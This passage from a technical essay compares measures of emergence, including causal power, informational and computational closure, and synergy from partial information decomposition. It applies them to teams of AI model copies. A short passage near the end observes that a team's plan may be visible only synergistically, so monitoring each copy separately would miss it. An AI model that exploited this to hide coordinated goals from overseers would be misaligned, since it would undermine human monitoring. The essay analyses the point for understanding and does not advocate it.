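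CP can rise even when information is lost. In Jansma and Hoel's six-state system, the good grouping consists of three equal pairs, so uniform weights on the states give uniform weights on the pairs. Multiplying each level's CP by log₂ n, where n is the number of states at that level, gives about 1.63 bits for the micro level and 1.33 bits for the pairs. The grouping therefore loses 0.3 bits while raising CP by 0.21.

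With matched weights, CP rises whenever a grouping keeps a larger share of the information than it keeps of log₂ n. That makes CP a sensible measure of efficient compression, but Hoel wants more from a theory of emergence. In his essay *Now published*, he criticises rival theories for defining what makes macro levels successful compressions rather than what they add.

Hoel shows that gains in CP no longer require separate uniform weights at each level. In his example, eight states form two blocks of four, and the system moves at random within its block. CP is higher for the blocks than for the states even though he uses the observed frequencies at both levels. If all eight states are equally frequent, the information is 1 bit at both levels, and CP rises from ⅓ to 1 because the divisor falls from 3 to 1.

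The stronger claim, that the existence of emergence does not depend on the weights, is false for CP. If each of four states always leads back to itself, CP is already 1 with uniform weights, and Hoel agrees that such a system has no causal emergence. If the weights are instead 0.4, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.1, the information falls to 1.72 bits and CP to 0.86. Grouping the first two states together and the last two together gives each group a weight of ½ and returns CP to 1, so the system now counts as emergent even though its behaviour hasn't changed.

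Hoel removes the size term because EI grows with the number of states, so it cannot show whether causal relationships become stronger or weaker from one level to the next. The perfect switch and the perfect 256-setting dial differ in EI, but both have a CP of 1, which is right if the aim is to measure how reliable the control is. Hoel adds that an analyst who wants a single detailed level can bring the size term back and weigh it against CP.

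The drawback is that a high CP can be easy to obtain. If a system has two regions of states and never leaves the one it starts in, treating each region as one macro state gives a CP of 1, however complicated the events inside. Hoel thinks that sufficiently large and structured systems may always have some level with a CP near 1.

Raw sufficiency and necessity avoid this problem because their formulas do not divide by log₂ n. Averaged over the transitions of the random four-state chain, sufficiency plus necessity minus 1 rises from 0.33 to 1 with matched weights. In the system whose four states never change, it is 1 at both levels as long as every state has some weight. This combined measure answers the objection about weights better than CP does. It averages Eells's measure, so its gains arise because broader effects are easier to produce. Grouping effects can never lower average sufficiency,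 and only necessity limits how much the analyst can group them. However, the rise from 0.66 to 1 and all of Jansma and Hoel's results use determinism and specificity, whose formulas do divide by log₂ n.

### Searching without trying everything

A computer can score all 4,140 partitions of eight states, but 40 states have about 10³⁵, so Jansma and Hoel use a greedy search. They try every merger of two groups, keep the few that give the highest CP, and repeat until only one group remains. Following a single branch from 40 states takes 10,660 trial mergers. A greedy search may miss a grouping that raises CP only when it is complete. Jansma and Hoel's own single-level systems have such groupings, because they consist of rings of states and no partial merger of a ring simplifies its behaviour.

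Another shortcut is to consider only one family of groupings. *A Law of Emergence* (Chen, 2025) divides a grid into square blocks and compares block sizes. In a standard model of magnetism, EI per block rises from 0.03 bits for single cells to 1.46 for blocks 16 cells wide, then falls to 1.08 at 32. Chen presents a peak at intermediate size as a law for systems with local interactions, but the main derivation shows a peak only in a lower bound on EI, and EI itself need not follow that bound. The second test, with 400 simulated agents that leave trails for each other, is weak evidence. EI is highest for blocks 8 cells wide, at 0.86 bits, but widths of 2 and 4 score about 0.76, with standard errors around 0.05. Even a clear peak would not identify an agent, because a block contains whichever agents happen to be passing through.

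Singular value decomposition avoids the search over scales. It breaks a transition matrix into independent patterns, and each singular value measures how strongly one pattern of differences between starting states persists after one step. Jiang Zhang and colleagues developed the method to estimate gains in EI, and Hoel adapted it. The copy's singular values are 1, 1, 0 and 0. Every Markov chain has a first value of at least 1, so Hoel ignores it. Of the remaining three values (1, 0 and 0), the largest exceeds their average by 0.67. Sufficiency plus necessity minus 1 rises by the same amount from the copy's micro level to the level of drafting and checking.

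For Hoel's two systems with groups of four, the method gives one positive contribution of 0.61 in the top-heavy system and three in the other (0.49, 0.06 and 0.06). It estimates how much there is to gain but doesn't list which states belong together, and it still needs the full transition matrix.

Researchers who have only recordings of a system must learn both the macro variables and their dynamics. In *Neural Information Squeezer for Causal Emergence*, Zhang and Liu (2022) use an encoder to turn the micro state into a shorter list of macro variables, a second network to predict the next macro state, and a decoder to turn that into a prediction of the next micro state. The decoder is the encoder run backwards, with random numbers in place of the discarded information. Zhang and Liu train the model on micro predictions, then try different numbers of macro variables and choose the number with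 the highest EI per variable.

The decoder prevents a trivial solution in which the encoder maps every micro state to the same number and the macro law is that the number never changes. This law would look perfectly reliable when tested on all the values the number might have had, but it would be useless for predicting the micro state. *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* (2026) likewise requires both that the macro level of any usable coarse-graining reproduce the dynamics and that a macro state be able to stand in for the micro states it summarises.

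In one test, two sensors measured the position and velocity of an object on a spring, with equal and opposite errors. The method correctly chose two macro variables and recovered the true motion. In another, it learned to group seven states that lead randomly to one another and to keep the eighth separate. But it still has the normalisation problem. Zhang and Liu prove that, in a well-trained model, the macro dynamics carry the same mutual information however many variables they use, so dividing by the number of variables again favours using fewer. Only the requirement that predictions be accurate stops the method from using too few.

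Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Finding emergence in data by maximizing effective information*, make EI part of the training objective. They maximise the EI of the macro dynamics while keeping the error in predicting the micro state below a threshold, and give rare macro states extra weight to imitate uniform interventions. They tested the method on a simulated epidemic, using noisy duplicate measurements of the healthy and infected shares of a population. The training data left out every case in which a third or less of the population was still healthy, but the model predicted those cases better than the alternatives did. In brain scans of 830 people watching the same film, the method found a single macro variable that summarises much of the activity.

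Yang and colleagues say the threshold also deals with Eberhardt and Lee's objections about ambiguous interventions and mismatched time steps. It limits these problems but doesn't remove them, because it allows an average error of 0.3 standard deviations. A macro state can therefore still group micro states with somewhat different effects.

### Several levels instead of one

In Hoel's revised theory, macro causes add to micro causes instead of replacing them. For the ten copies working on a program, individual components, single copies and the whole team could all make causal contributions at once. A search for the agent based on causal level could then produce several candidates.

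The candidate levels also can't always be ordered from finest to coarsest. For the single copy, one contributing level merges planning and writing, and another merges testing and fixing, so neither is a finer version of the other.

Hoel suggests in his essay that the distribution of contributions matters for free will. He thinks free will requires that a person's psychological states dominate the hierarchy formed by body and brain. Jansma and Hoel make the weaker demand that human psychology contribute significantly, and they argue that brain implants linking people to AI should preserve that contribution.

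Neither condition is enough to identify an agent. The coin shaken inside one of two sealed boxes gets 0.59 of its final CP of 1 from grouping its positions by box. Jansma and Hoel's rings have a single contributing macro level, but the system in them only stays in its current state or moves to the next one.

CP also gives poor guidance about borders. The CP of two unrelated systems taken together is the average of their separate CPs, weighted by log₂ n, whereas their EIs add. The copy has a CP of ½, and an unrelated switch that always keeps its position has a CP of 1, so the pair has a CP of 0.67. Choosing the border with the highest CP would mean keeping the switch and leaving out the copy.

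## Levels that predict themselves: closure and lumpability

EI and CP rank levels by a score, so which level ranks highest depends on how the score treats probabilities and the number of states. Another approach is to check whether each level can be predicted from its own variables alone, as software can. When a computer executes the command c = a + b, the new value of c depends on the values of a and b, whatever the individual electrons are doing. A programmer can therefore predict and change the program's behaviour without knowing anything about electrons.

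In *Software in the natural world*, Rosas, Geiger and colleagues (2024) turn this idea into a test for systems that change over time, such as brains and gases. They call a macro level software-like if every difference that affects its future is visible at that level.

### Two machines for one macro level

The test builds on computational mechanics, a field pioneered by the physicist Jim Crutchfield, which groups a system's histories by what they predict. Two histories belong to the same causal state if they give the same probabilities for every possible future. The causal states, together with the probabilities of moving between them and of the system's output at each move, make up the system's ε-machine (epsilon-machine). This is the simplest model that predicts the system's future as well as its full history does.

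The copy that is always planning, writing, testing or fixing has two causal states, which correspond to drafting and checking. After planning or writing, it tests or fixes with equal probability, so the probabilities of its future steps are the same in both cases. They are also the same after testing as after fixing. Its ε-machine alternates between the two states.

Rosas and colleagues build two machines that predict a macro level's future. The macro level's ε-machine uses only the macro history. The υ-machine (upsilon-machine) uses the micro history but keeps only the distinctions that affect the macro future. The υ-machine never predicts worse than the ε-machine, and it predicts better whenever the coarse-graining has discarded relevant information.

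### Three kinds of closure

A macro level has informational closure if micro details add nothing to predictions of its future. For a macro process Z and a micro process X, this means that

I(past of Z; future of Z) = I(past of X; future of Z)

for futures of every length. It has causal closure if the causal states of its ε-machine and its υ-machine match one to one. Someone who wants to control the macro level's future can then do so by setting macro variables, without checking how the micro level realises them.

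A macro level is computationally closed if its ε-machine is a coarse-graining of the micro level's ε-machine. Coarse-graining the system and then modelling the result therefore gives the same machine as modelling the system and then coarse-graining the model. This resembles the way physicists use renormalisation.

Rosas and colleagues prove that informational and causal closure always coincide in systems with discrete states whose statistics do not change over time. The υ-machine is the coarsest model that predicts the macro future perfectly, so a macro machine that predicts equally well must draw the same distinctions. The result is surprising because two machines could apparently carry the same amount of information while drawing different distinctions.

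Rosas and colleagues note that their definition of causal closure guarantees control only if the micro description covers the whole system. If the description leaves something out, closure concerns only prediction. For example, suppose two copies both start work when a test fails, and the description omits the test. Each copy can then perfectly predict the other, although starting one by hand does nothing to the other.

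If the macro state depends only on the present micro state, informational closure implies computational closure. This can fail when the macro state depends on past micro states. For example, a level whose state is the previous micro state is informationally closed, but its machine is generally not a coarse-graining of the micro machine.

The reverse implication fails even for ordinary coarse-grainings. For macro levels that depend only on the present micro state, computational closure is the weaker condition and rules out nothing that passes the other two, so it is odd to treat it as an extra requirement. Quanta Magazine's *The New Math of How Large-Scale Order Emerges* does so. In it, the neuroscientist Anil Seth, one of Rosas's co-authors, says that a useful coarse-grained description is not enough for emergence, and the article presents computational closure as what is missing. For these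 levels, computational closure instead adds an account of which part of the system's computation happens at that level.

### Checking a grouping by hand

For a Markov chain, closure can be checked directly from the transition matrix. A grouping is strongly lumpable if all the states in a group have the same total probability of moving to each group. The macro level is then also a Markov chain, whatever the starting distribution. The grouping into drafting and checking passes this test, because planning and writing both lead to checking with probability 1, and testing and fixing both lead back to drafting.

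Rosas and colleagues use another four-state chain to show how a grouping can fail. One can read its states as the last two tosses of a fair coin, with the older toss first:

| Now | HH next | HT next | TH next | TT next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH | ½ | ½ | 0 | 0 |
| HT | 0 | 0 | ½ | ½ |
| TH | ½ | ½ | 0 | 0 |
| TT | 0 | 0 | ½ | ½ |

If the analyst groups the states by the older toss, as {HH, HT} and {TH, TT}, the total probability of moving to HH or HT is 1 from HH but 0 from HT. Because these totals differ, the grouping fails the test. The macro history is a series of fair tosses, so it doesn't help predict the next group, but the micro state determines the next group because the latest toss becomes the older one.

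Now suppose the analyst groups the states by the latest toss, as {HH, TH} and {HT, TT}. The probability of moving to HH or TH is ½ from every state, so the grouping passes. Knowing the micro state doesn't help predict the next toss, but only because the tosses are independent, so knowing the current group doesn't help either.

The older-toss grouping also shows why computational closure is weaker. Its macro history looks like pure chance, so its ε-machine has a single state, and a one-state machine is a coarse-graining of any machine. The grouping is only weakly lumpable, meaning that the macro level is a Markov chain for some starting distributions, such as the uniform one, but not all. If the system always starts in HT, the older toss is certain to change from heads to tails at the first step.

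Rosas and colleagues prove that informationally closed levels correspond to strongly lumpable groupings of the causal states, and computationally closed levels to weakly lumpable ones. The result about informational closure requires that the system can get from any causal state to any other and isn't restricted to returning at fixed intervals. Because causal states always form a Markov chain, the theorem also covers systems whose future depends on more than their present state.

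Applying the row test to the original states can be too strict, because it ignores the macro history. Suppose a system cycles through states 1, 2, 3 and 4, and we group them into {1, 2} and {3, 4}. From state 1 the system stays in the same group, but from state 2 it moves to the other, so the grouping fails the test. Yet the last two macro states determine exactly where the system is in its cycle. The macro history therefore predicts the next macro state perfectly, and the macro level is informationally closed.

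### A gas and a memory

The Ehrenfest model describes a gas in two connected chambers. At each step, a randomly chosen molecule moves to the other chamber with a fixed probability q. If 30 of 40 molecules are on the left, the number on the left falls with probability ¾q and rises with probability ¼q, whichever 30 they are. The count is therefore closed, and an analyst can simulate it exactly with 41 macro states instead of about a trillion arrangements of molecules.

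The same shortcut works for some simulations of people. Rosas and colleagues describe a model of refugees moving between locations in which, under certain conditions, the number of people at each place is closed. The number of busy copies in a team of ten would also be closed if the copies were interchangeable, but not if it mattered which copy was busy, for example because the others were waiting for one copy to finish.

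The Hopfield network is a more striking case. It is a simple model of memory in which connected neurons switch on and off. The connection strengths store a set of patterns, and the network can recover a whole pattern from a damaged version. Rosas and colleagues describe the network's state by its overlap with each stored pattern, which is 1 for a perfect match, −1 for the exact opposite and near 0 for no relation. The input to each neuron depends only on these overlaps, so the overlaps are closed.

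Suppose 100 neurons store one pattern and 80 of them currently match it. The overlap is (80 − 20)/100 = 0.6, and each neuron matches the pattern at the next step with probability

(1 + tanh(0.6β)) / 2,

where a higher β means less noise. If β is 2, the probability is 92%, whichever 80 neurons match now. The network moves closer to the stored pattern, and an observer can follow its progress without looking at a single neuron.

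Rosas and colleagues conclude that memory retrieval in this network happens at the macro level. They see the analysis as an objective way to establish when a neural process carries out a higher-level computation. However, the proof relies on a simple formula for the connection strengths. The weights of a trained language model don't follow one, so an analyst would have to find suitable macro variables and then check that they are closed.

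### How far a level falls short

Exact closure is rare in real systems, so it helps to have a measure of how nearly a level achieves it. Barnett and Seth (2021), in *Dynamical independence*, developed one that Rosas and colleagues later built on. A macro level Y is dynamically independent of the micro level X if X's past adds nothing to predictions of Y once Y's own past is known. Any departure from this is the dynamical dependence,

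T(X → Y) = H(next Y | past of Y) − H(next Y | past of Y and X).

In the coin example, it is 1 − 0 = 1 bit for the older toss and 1 − 1 = 0 bits for the latest toss.

Barnett and Seth had in mind cases such as a flock of starlings, which seems to have a life of its own although it consists only of birds. In their clearest example, a galaxy, the average position and total momentum of the stars predict themselves perfectly, with no information about any single star. A macro variable chosen at random almost certainly would not predict itself this way. For linear systems, they show how to search numerically for the macro variables that depend least on the micro level.

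Another measure compares two ways of predicting the next macro state. Kaiwei Liu and Jiang Zhang present it in *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining*, which uses category theory, the branch of mathematics that studies structures and the maps between them. If K is the micro dynamics, f the coarse-graining and M a proposed macro rule, then

closure defect = the largest distance between f(K(x)) and M(f(x)),

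taken over all the micro states x that the analyst cares about. The first expression runs the micro system and then coarse-grains the result, while the second coarse-grains first and then applies the macro rule.

This measures the fault in the modified four-state chain that was a problem for EI. In that chain, the true probability of leaving the group {1, 2, 3} is 0 or 10%, depending on the state, but Hoel's averaging rule gives 3.3%. The defect, measured as a difference in probability, is 6.7 percentage points. A rule that gives 5% lowers the defect to 5 points, the minimum for this grouping.

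Even a small defect can cause large errors over time. A system that starts in state 1 stays there, but the 5% rule gives it a 64% chance of reaching state 4 within 20 steps. With zero defect, such errors cannot occur, because a macro rule that is exact for one step is exact for any number of steps. Exact closure also removes both faults that *Causal Emergence*, by Eberhardt and Lee, identifies in Hoel's first theory. Every way of setting a macro state has the same macro effect, and coarse-graining before or after skipping time steps gives the same result.

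### Noise, constants and duplicates

Liu and Zhang treat closure as a requirement for a good macro model, but not as evidence of emergence. One reason is that grouping all the states into one satisfies it, since a constant leaves nothing to predict. Rosas and colleagues themselves discuss this awkward case and two others. Any part of a system that is pure noise is closed, because micro details don't help predict it. If a system contains two exact duplicates of one process, each is closed, so the analyst counts two levels where there is only one.

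The copy that alternates between drafting and checking is an extreme case, because all 15 of its groupings are informationally closed. Its future depends only on whether it is drafting or checking now. In 12 of the groupings, a long enough macro history reveals which it is doing. In the other three, the macro future doesn't depend on this, since two behave like a fair coin and one is constant. By comparison, CP gains pick out four levels.

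To solve this problem, Rosas and colleagues compare ε-machines instead of groupings. Noise and constants both have a single-state machine, so they count as trivial, and duplicates share one machine. This reduces the 15 closed groupings to a much better summary of what the copy does, consisting of two machines: the trivial one and one that alternates between drafting and checking.

It still doesn't identify agents. Some quantities that never change have non-trivial machines. In one of Rosas and colleagues' examples, cells in a row switch on and off, but the number that are on stays odd or stays even, depending on how the row started. Whether that number is odd or even is a closed level that stores one bit, and it has no goals. The count of gas molecules has no goals either, even though it tends to drift back towards an equal split after a disturbance.

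Some agents may also fail the closure test, because living things are often sensitive to small details. A single changed letter of DNA, for example, can be fatal. Rosas suggested to Quanta Magazine that organisms might even benefit from such leaks between levels, because the large scale sometimes has to respond to the small. If he is right, an analyst who insisted on exact closure would overlook organisms because of a trait that benefits them.

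Another difficulty is that agents respond to their surroundings. Romeo's next move depends on where the wall is, so nobody can predict it from his past alone. Barnett and Seth allow for this by including the environment's history in both terms of their measure. But they take the border between system and environment as given, so we cannot use their measure to find it.

If a chatbot's weights are fixed and the user's messages count as environment, the probabilities for its next word depend only on the text so far. The transcript is therefore closed, ignoring tiny numerical differences between machines. That is a good reason to describe the conversation without mentioning the data centres that produce the replies. But closure does not settle whether the goals belong to the character, the whole model or a routing mechanism inside it, because the transcript would be closed in each case.

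### Is a valid description enough?

In *Causal Emergence 2.0*, Hoel objects that closure only identifies which macro levels are valid descriptions, and so appropriate compressions, of the micro level. It doesn't measure what a macro level adds to the system's causal workings. For example, if each of eight states always leads back to itself, grouping them into two blocks of four gives a closed level. But the blocks add nothing causally, because the micro level is already perfectly reliable. Giulio Tononi drew the same contrast for Quanta Magazine, saying that Rosas and colleagues ask that the macro level predict itself as well as the micro level predicts it, whereas he and Hoel ask for more causal information at the macro level than at the micro level.

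Hoel is right about what closure measures, but an analyst may not need anything more. Carroll and Parola, in *What Emergence Can Possibly Mean* (2024), take the basic feature of emergence to be a macro theory that predicts accurately from much less data than the micro description contains. A closed level gives this to someone who has to forecast or steer a system. Strong lumpability also avoids the dispute over how to weight interventions, because it depends only on the transition matrix.

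Closure leaves many levels to choose from, always including the micro level and the constant. Rosas and colleagues offer some help by dividing the information a system carries from past to future into the part a closed level carries and the part that stays below it. For the copy, the level of drafting and checking carries the whole bit, while the groupings that look like coin tosses carry none.

Analysts invent the candidate macro levels, but they cannot choose which of them are closed, and in a complex system most are not. This makes closed levels objective in a modest sense, which is a reply to the sceptical view of the complex-systems researcher Chris Adami, who told Quanta Magazine that "the macroscale is just degrees of freedom that you've invented." It doesn't make closed levels new in any deeper sense, and *Emergence* (2025), a review of the concept across several sciences, finds it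 unclear how the three closures relate to the idea of emergence as novelty.

Rosas and colleagues acknowledge that their theory is hard to apply to data from large systems, because the ε-machines can be very large and hard to estimate. Existing algorithms can find groupings that are lumpable or nearly so, and some can handle noisy measurements. But they can settle on a grouping that looks like pure noise, which meets the lumpability condition perfectly, so researchers have had to add procedures to steer the search away from such groupings.

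## Wholes that carry information their parts lack: synergy measures

A closed level can be predicted without looking below it, but closure doesn't show how the information behind the prediction is spread among the system's parts. One part might carry all of it, every part might carry a copy, or it might be available only from several parts together, in which case it is called synergistic. A theory of causal emergence separate from Hoel's builds on synergy.

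### Splitting information between two sources

Suppose two copies of a model each choose one of two names for a function at random, and the program compiles only if the names match. One copy's choice doesn't help predict whether the program compiles, so it carries 0 bits of information about the outcome. The two choices together determine the outcome, so the pair carries 1 bit.

Paul Williams and Randall Beer introduced a general way to describe such cases in 2010, called partial information decomposition (PID). It divides what two sources, X₁ and X₂, reveal about a target Y into four amounts. Redundant information (Red) is available from either source, unique information (Un₁ or Un₂) from only one of them, and synergistic information (Syn) only from both together. The amounts have to satisfy three equations:

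I(X₁;Y) = Red + Un₁

I(X₂;Y) = Red + Un₂

I(X₁,X₂;Y) = Red + Un₁ + Un₂ + Syn

Three equations cannot determine four unknowns, so the analyst has to supply one more number, usually by choosing a formula for redundancy. The equations do fix the difference between redundancy and synergy:

Red − Syn = I(X₁;Y) + I(X₂;Y) − I(X₁,X₂;Y).

Any formula that finds an extra bit of redundancy therefore also finds an extra bit of synergy.

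Sometimes the choice makes no difference. In the function-name example, neither source carries any information alone, so redundancy is 0 and synergy is 1 bit as long as no amount is negative. But suppose the team releases the program only if both copies approve it, and each approves independently half the time. Each copy's vote then carries 0.311 bits about the release, and the two votes together carry 0.811. *Between Hi-Fi and MMI* (Van Santen, Rosseel and Marinazzo, 2026) shows that redundancy here can be anything from 0 to 0.311 bits, so synergy can be anything from 0.189 to 0.5. Published measures give values at both ends of this range and in between.

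A popular choice is minimum mutual information (MMI), which sets redundancy to the smaller of I(X₁;Y) and I(X₂;Y). This is the most redundancy the equations allow without making any amount negative, so MMI also gives the most synergy.

### Emergence as synergy over time

*Reconciling emergences* (Rosas, Mediano and colleagues, 2020) applies the decomposition to systems that change over time. The sources are the present states of the parts, and the target is the system's future. A macro feature V, computed from the present state, is causally emergent if it carries information about that future that no part carries by itself. "Causal" here means predictive, so analysts can apply the theory to recordings as well as interventions.

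V cannot carry any information about the future that the complete micro state lacks, but it can carry more than any single part does. A stricter test compares V with every pair of parts, or with every group of k parts.

Rosas and colleagues prove that a system has an emergent feature exactly when its parts carry synergistic information about its future. An analyst can therefore check whether such a feature exists without having a candidate in mind.

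Emergence takes two forms in this theory. In downward causation, the feature predicts something about an individual part that no part predicts on its own. For example, the first switch in a row might turn on whenever an even number of switches were on a moment ago, while the others flip at random. In causal decoupling, the feature predicts a collective property, such as its own next value, in a way that no part does. Rosas and colleagues compare a decoupled feature that predicts nothing about any single part to a "statistical ghost". A system can show both forms at once.

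The full decomposition is hard to calculate, so they also offer a practical score:

Ψ = I(V now; V next) − Σ I(Xⱼ now; V next),

where the sum runs over all the parts. A positive score is enough to establish emergence in their sense, but a zero or negative score is inconclusive.

### Parity, copies and frozen bits

In a two-bit example, V is the parity of the bits, meaning whether the number of 1s is even or odd. At each step, the system moves with equal probability to either of the two states with the same parity, so 00 and 11 each lead to 00 or 11, and 01 and 10 each lead to 01 or 10. Present parity predicts future parity perfectly, giving 1 bit of information, while neither bit alone predicts it. The score is therefore 1 − 0 − 0 = 1. Present parity also gives no information about the next value of either bit, so this is pure causal decoupling.

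If ten parts all hold the same bit, and it never changes, the shared value gives 1 bit of information about its own future. Each part also gives that bit, so the score is 1 − 10 = −9, or 1 − n for n parts. There is no synergy here, but the score falls far below zero because it subtracts the same redundant bit ten times.

The final example is a system of two independent bits that never change. Their parity never changes either, and neither bit alone reveals it, so the score is again 1. But the bits don't interact, and their parity stays constant only because each bit does.

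Whether the frozen bits contain synergy depends on the redundancy function. Each bit carries 1 bit of information about the system's future state, and together they carry 2. Redundancy and synergy must therefore be equal, but they can have any value from 0 to 1 bit. Williams and Beer's original measure, I_min, compares how much each source reveals about each possible outcome and averages the smaller amounts. Each source always reveals 1 bit, so I_min gives 1 bit of redundancy and hence 1 bit of synergy, as does MMI.

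Critics replied that the sources reveal equal amounts of information, but about different halves of the state. *A Bivariate Measure of Redundant Information* (2012) proposed a measure that gives 0 redundancy in this case, as does BROJA, the measure later proposed in *Quantifying unique information* (2013). Both satisfy the identity property, which means that if the target consists of the two sources side by side, their redundancy equals the mutual information between them. The frozen bits have no synergy under these measures. Matthias, Makkeh and colleagues (2025), in *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition*, calculate that the bits have 0.415 bits of synergy under another measure.

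Rosas and colleagues say that a positive score establishes emergence under any decomposition that meets certain basic conditions. BROJA must fail at least one of these conditions, because it finds no synergy in a system that scores 1. The synergy measure that Rosas and colleagues propose gives 1 bit for the same system. It measures the most information one can disclose about the target while revealing nothing about any single part. Disclosing the parity of the two frozen bits reveals neither bit but narrows four possible futures to two. The measure reasonably defines information that no part has, but a positive value doesn't show that the parts interact.

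Adding parity as a source makes the problem worse. The first bit, the second bit and the parity each carry 1 bit about the future state, which contains only 2 bits, so they must overlap if no amount is negative. But any two of them are independent and together specify the whole state, so the identity property implies that no two of them overlap. Matthias and colleagues use this example to strengthen an earlier impossibility proof. For three or more sources, no decomposition can satisfy the identity property, be unaffected by how the outcomes are labelled and always have non-negative amounts. The formal definition of emergence always involves at least three sources, because it compares a feature with at least two parts.

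Lyu, Clark and Raviv (2026), in *Structural Impossibility of Antichain-Lattice Partial Information Decomposition*, argue that better axioms cannot solve this. They construct two systems in which every amount in the decomposition is the same but the total information differs. If they are right, the list of amounts is too coarse to describe systems with three or more sources.

### The measures side by side

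The table compares all the measures so far on three small systems: the pair of bits that preserves its parity, the frozen bits, and a pair in which the first bit never changes and the second is random. The macro feature is the parity in the first two systems and the first bit in the third.

| System | EI, micro → macro (bits) | CP, micro → macro | Macro level closed? | Score Ψ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
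| Only the parity is preserved | 1 → 1 | 0.5 → 1 | Yes | 1 |
| Only the first bit is preserved | 1 → 1 | 0.5 → 1 | Yes | 0 |
| Both bits are frozen | 2 → 1 | 1 → 1 | Yes | 1 |

When only the parity is preserved, there is no causal emergence under Hoel's first theory and a gain of 0.5 under his second. The parity level is closed because both states with the same parity have the same chance of leading to each parity. The synergy score is 1 because neither bit alone reveals the parity.

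Preserving only the first bit gives the same transition matrix as preserving only the parity, but with the states renamed. Renaming 11 as 01, 01 as 10, and 10 as 11 turns the parity into the first bit. EI, CP and closure stay the same because they depend only on the matrix, but the synergy disappears because a single part now carries all the information that persists. Rosas and colleagues acknowledge that emergence, as they define it, always depends on the choice of parts. The choice seems natural for a team of ten copies, but the parts of a language model could be its neurons, its layers or something in between.

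The frozen bits show the opposite disagreement: there is no gain under Hoel's second theory, but the synergy score is as high as it can be for a one-bit feature. The two theories of causal emergence therefore measure different things. CP measures how reliable a level's transitions are relative to its number of states, while the synergy score measures how poorly the parts do as separate predictors.

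### Estimating synergy from data

With more parts, the decomposition has to distinguish many more ways of sharing information. Two sources give 4 amounts, three give 18, five give 7,579 and six give 7,828,352. Mutual information supplies only 63 equations for determining the six-source amounts. The practical score avoids this growth because it needs just one term for the feature and one for each part.

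Rosas and colleagues tested the score on the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a fixed rule. They set pairs of stable or moving patterns on a collision course and used the types of pattern present as the macro feature. The types present at the start carried 0.99 bits about the types present 1,000 steps later, and the score was 0.58. The feature carried at most 0.009 bits about any single cell. They also found a positive score in recordings from 64 electrodes on a macaque's brain, where they used the signals to estimate the monkey's wrist position and took that estimate as the feature.

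Another shortcut is to decompose the information for each pair of parts and take the median. For ten copies, this means 45 small calculations. The method requires no macro feature but misses synergy among larger groups. For example, if three bits preserve their joint parity and are otherwise random, every pair has zero synergy, although the score for the parity is 1.

In short recordings, even unrelated variables show some mutual information by chance. Researchers therefore shuffle the data to break the link between present and future, recalculate the score, and check that the original score is higher than the shuffled ones. Shuffling whole blocks of time preserves some of each variable's tendency to stay near its previous value, which could otherwise be mistaken for synergy.

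*Improved estimators of causal emergence for large systems* (Sas, Rosas and colleagues, 2026) corrects for the repeated subtraction of redundancy. The first correction adds back n − 1 times the information that all n parts share. For the ten copies of one bit, this raises the score from −9 to 0. Further corrections do the same for information that smaller groups share, and applying all the corrections gives the exact synergy under the chosen redundancy function.

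With the flock's centre of mass as the feature, the correction raises the score from −1.39 to 0.66 for ten simulated birds that circle tightly and do not avoid each other. For six schools of ten real fish, it raises the average from −0.01 to 0.98. With all the corrections, the tightly circling flock scores highest, whereas the original measure ranked it lowest.

These corrections bring back the dependence on a redundancy function. If the macro feature is the full state of two frozen bits, the original score is 2 − 1 − 1 = 0. MMI, the redundancy function Sas and colleagues use in their tests, adds 1 bit of supposed redundancy, so the system counts as emergent. A redundancy function with the identity property would add nothing and leave the score at 0.

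Averages such as a centre of mass can also score well without any interaction. Take ten independent, normally distributed quantities, each with a correlation of 0.9 between one step and the next. Their average scores 0.59 bits, and the first correction with MMI raises this to 1.14. Sas and colleagues' simulated birds still score 0.335 when they avoid each other so strongly that their movement is almost random. Shuffling the time steps does not control for this, because it destroys each animal's own persistence along with any interaction. A better baseline would combine fish from different schools, which cannot have influenced each other.

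### Should claims about AI use this framework?

AI researchers often describe a team of models, or a person working with a model, as more than the sum of its parts. Riedl and Rosas (2026) argue in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* that such claims are too vague to compare or dispute. They propose calling a system's behaviour emergent only if it carries synergistic information about outcomes that matter for the task. They apply this to attention heads (components inside language models), groups of models playing a guessing game, and people working with AI.

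Riedl and Rosas's argument about people and AI starts from questions the AI cannot answer alone. Riedl had found earlier that people still do better on these questions with the AI's help. The two researchers reason that the AI's answers carry almost no information about success here, so its unique contribution must be close to zero. If the questions are also hard for the person alone, redundancy must be close to zero too, and the remaining improvement must be synergy.

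The improvement shows that working together helps, but it does not establish synergy in the information-theoretic sense. If the variable for the AI records only whether it can answer alone, it has the same value for all these questions, and a variable that never changes carries no information, including synergy. Riedl and Rosas add that the earlier study also estimated a decomposition directly and found positive synergy, which is better evidence.

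Riedl and Rosas answer four objections. To the objection that simpler measures are enough, they reply that PID need not replace those measures but explains what each one captures. O-information, one alternative, gives the balance of redundancy and synergy and is much easier to compute. They accept it as an estimator but maintain that interpreting it requires the distinction between redundancy and synergy. They regard other frameworks, including causal abstraction and scale-based accounts of emergence, as complementary because these find macro variables or map interactions without classifying the information involved. The last objection is that networks, teams and human-AI pairs are too different for one theory. They consider this an empirical question, to be settled by whether predictions carry over from one to another.

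The distinction between redundancy and synergy is useful because ten models that all give the same answer can look as coordinated as ten that each supply a different piece. The claim to have a precise test of emergence is harder to accept, because whether a system like the frozen bits passes depends on the choice of redundancy measure, which can't be settled from the data. Riedl and Rosas concede that no redundancy measure is best for every purpose. They recommend also reporting results under a second measure that could disagree with the first, and checking the calculation on simple systems with known answers. They also warn that if the parts' terms in the score add up to almost zero, a positive value reflects the macro feature rather than synergy. But those terms add up to zero both for the frozen bits and for the pair that preserves only its parity, and every non-negative decomposition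 finds synergy in that pair.

### Synergy and goals

Synergy matters for agency when no part of a system reveals what the whole will do. Suppose that no single copy's conversation shows which feature the team will build next, but the ten conversations together do. Anyone who monitors the copies one at a time would miss what the team will build.

Information can be synergistic and persistent without being a goal. One can split a password into two random-looking strings, neither of which reveals anything about it alone, and lock them in separate safes. The information the strings carry about the password is then entirely synergistic and lasts as long as they do, but the safes have no goal.

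A group can also pursue a goal without synergy. If every copy keeps the same written plan, each copy's notes predict what the team will do, so the synergy score may be well below zero. Such a team may be better at reaching its goal, because the plan survives the loss of any copy. Riedl and Rosas note that redundancy makes systems robust, whereas the failure of a single part can destroy synergistic information. Redundancy may therefore support persistence like Romeo's better than synergy does.

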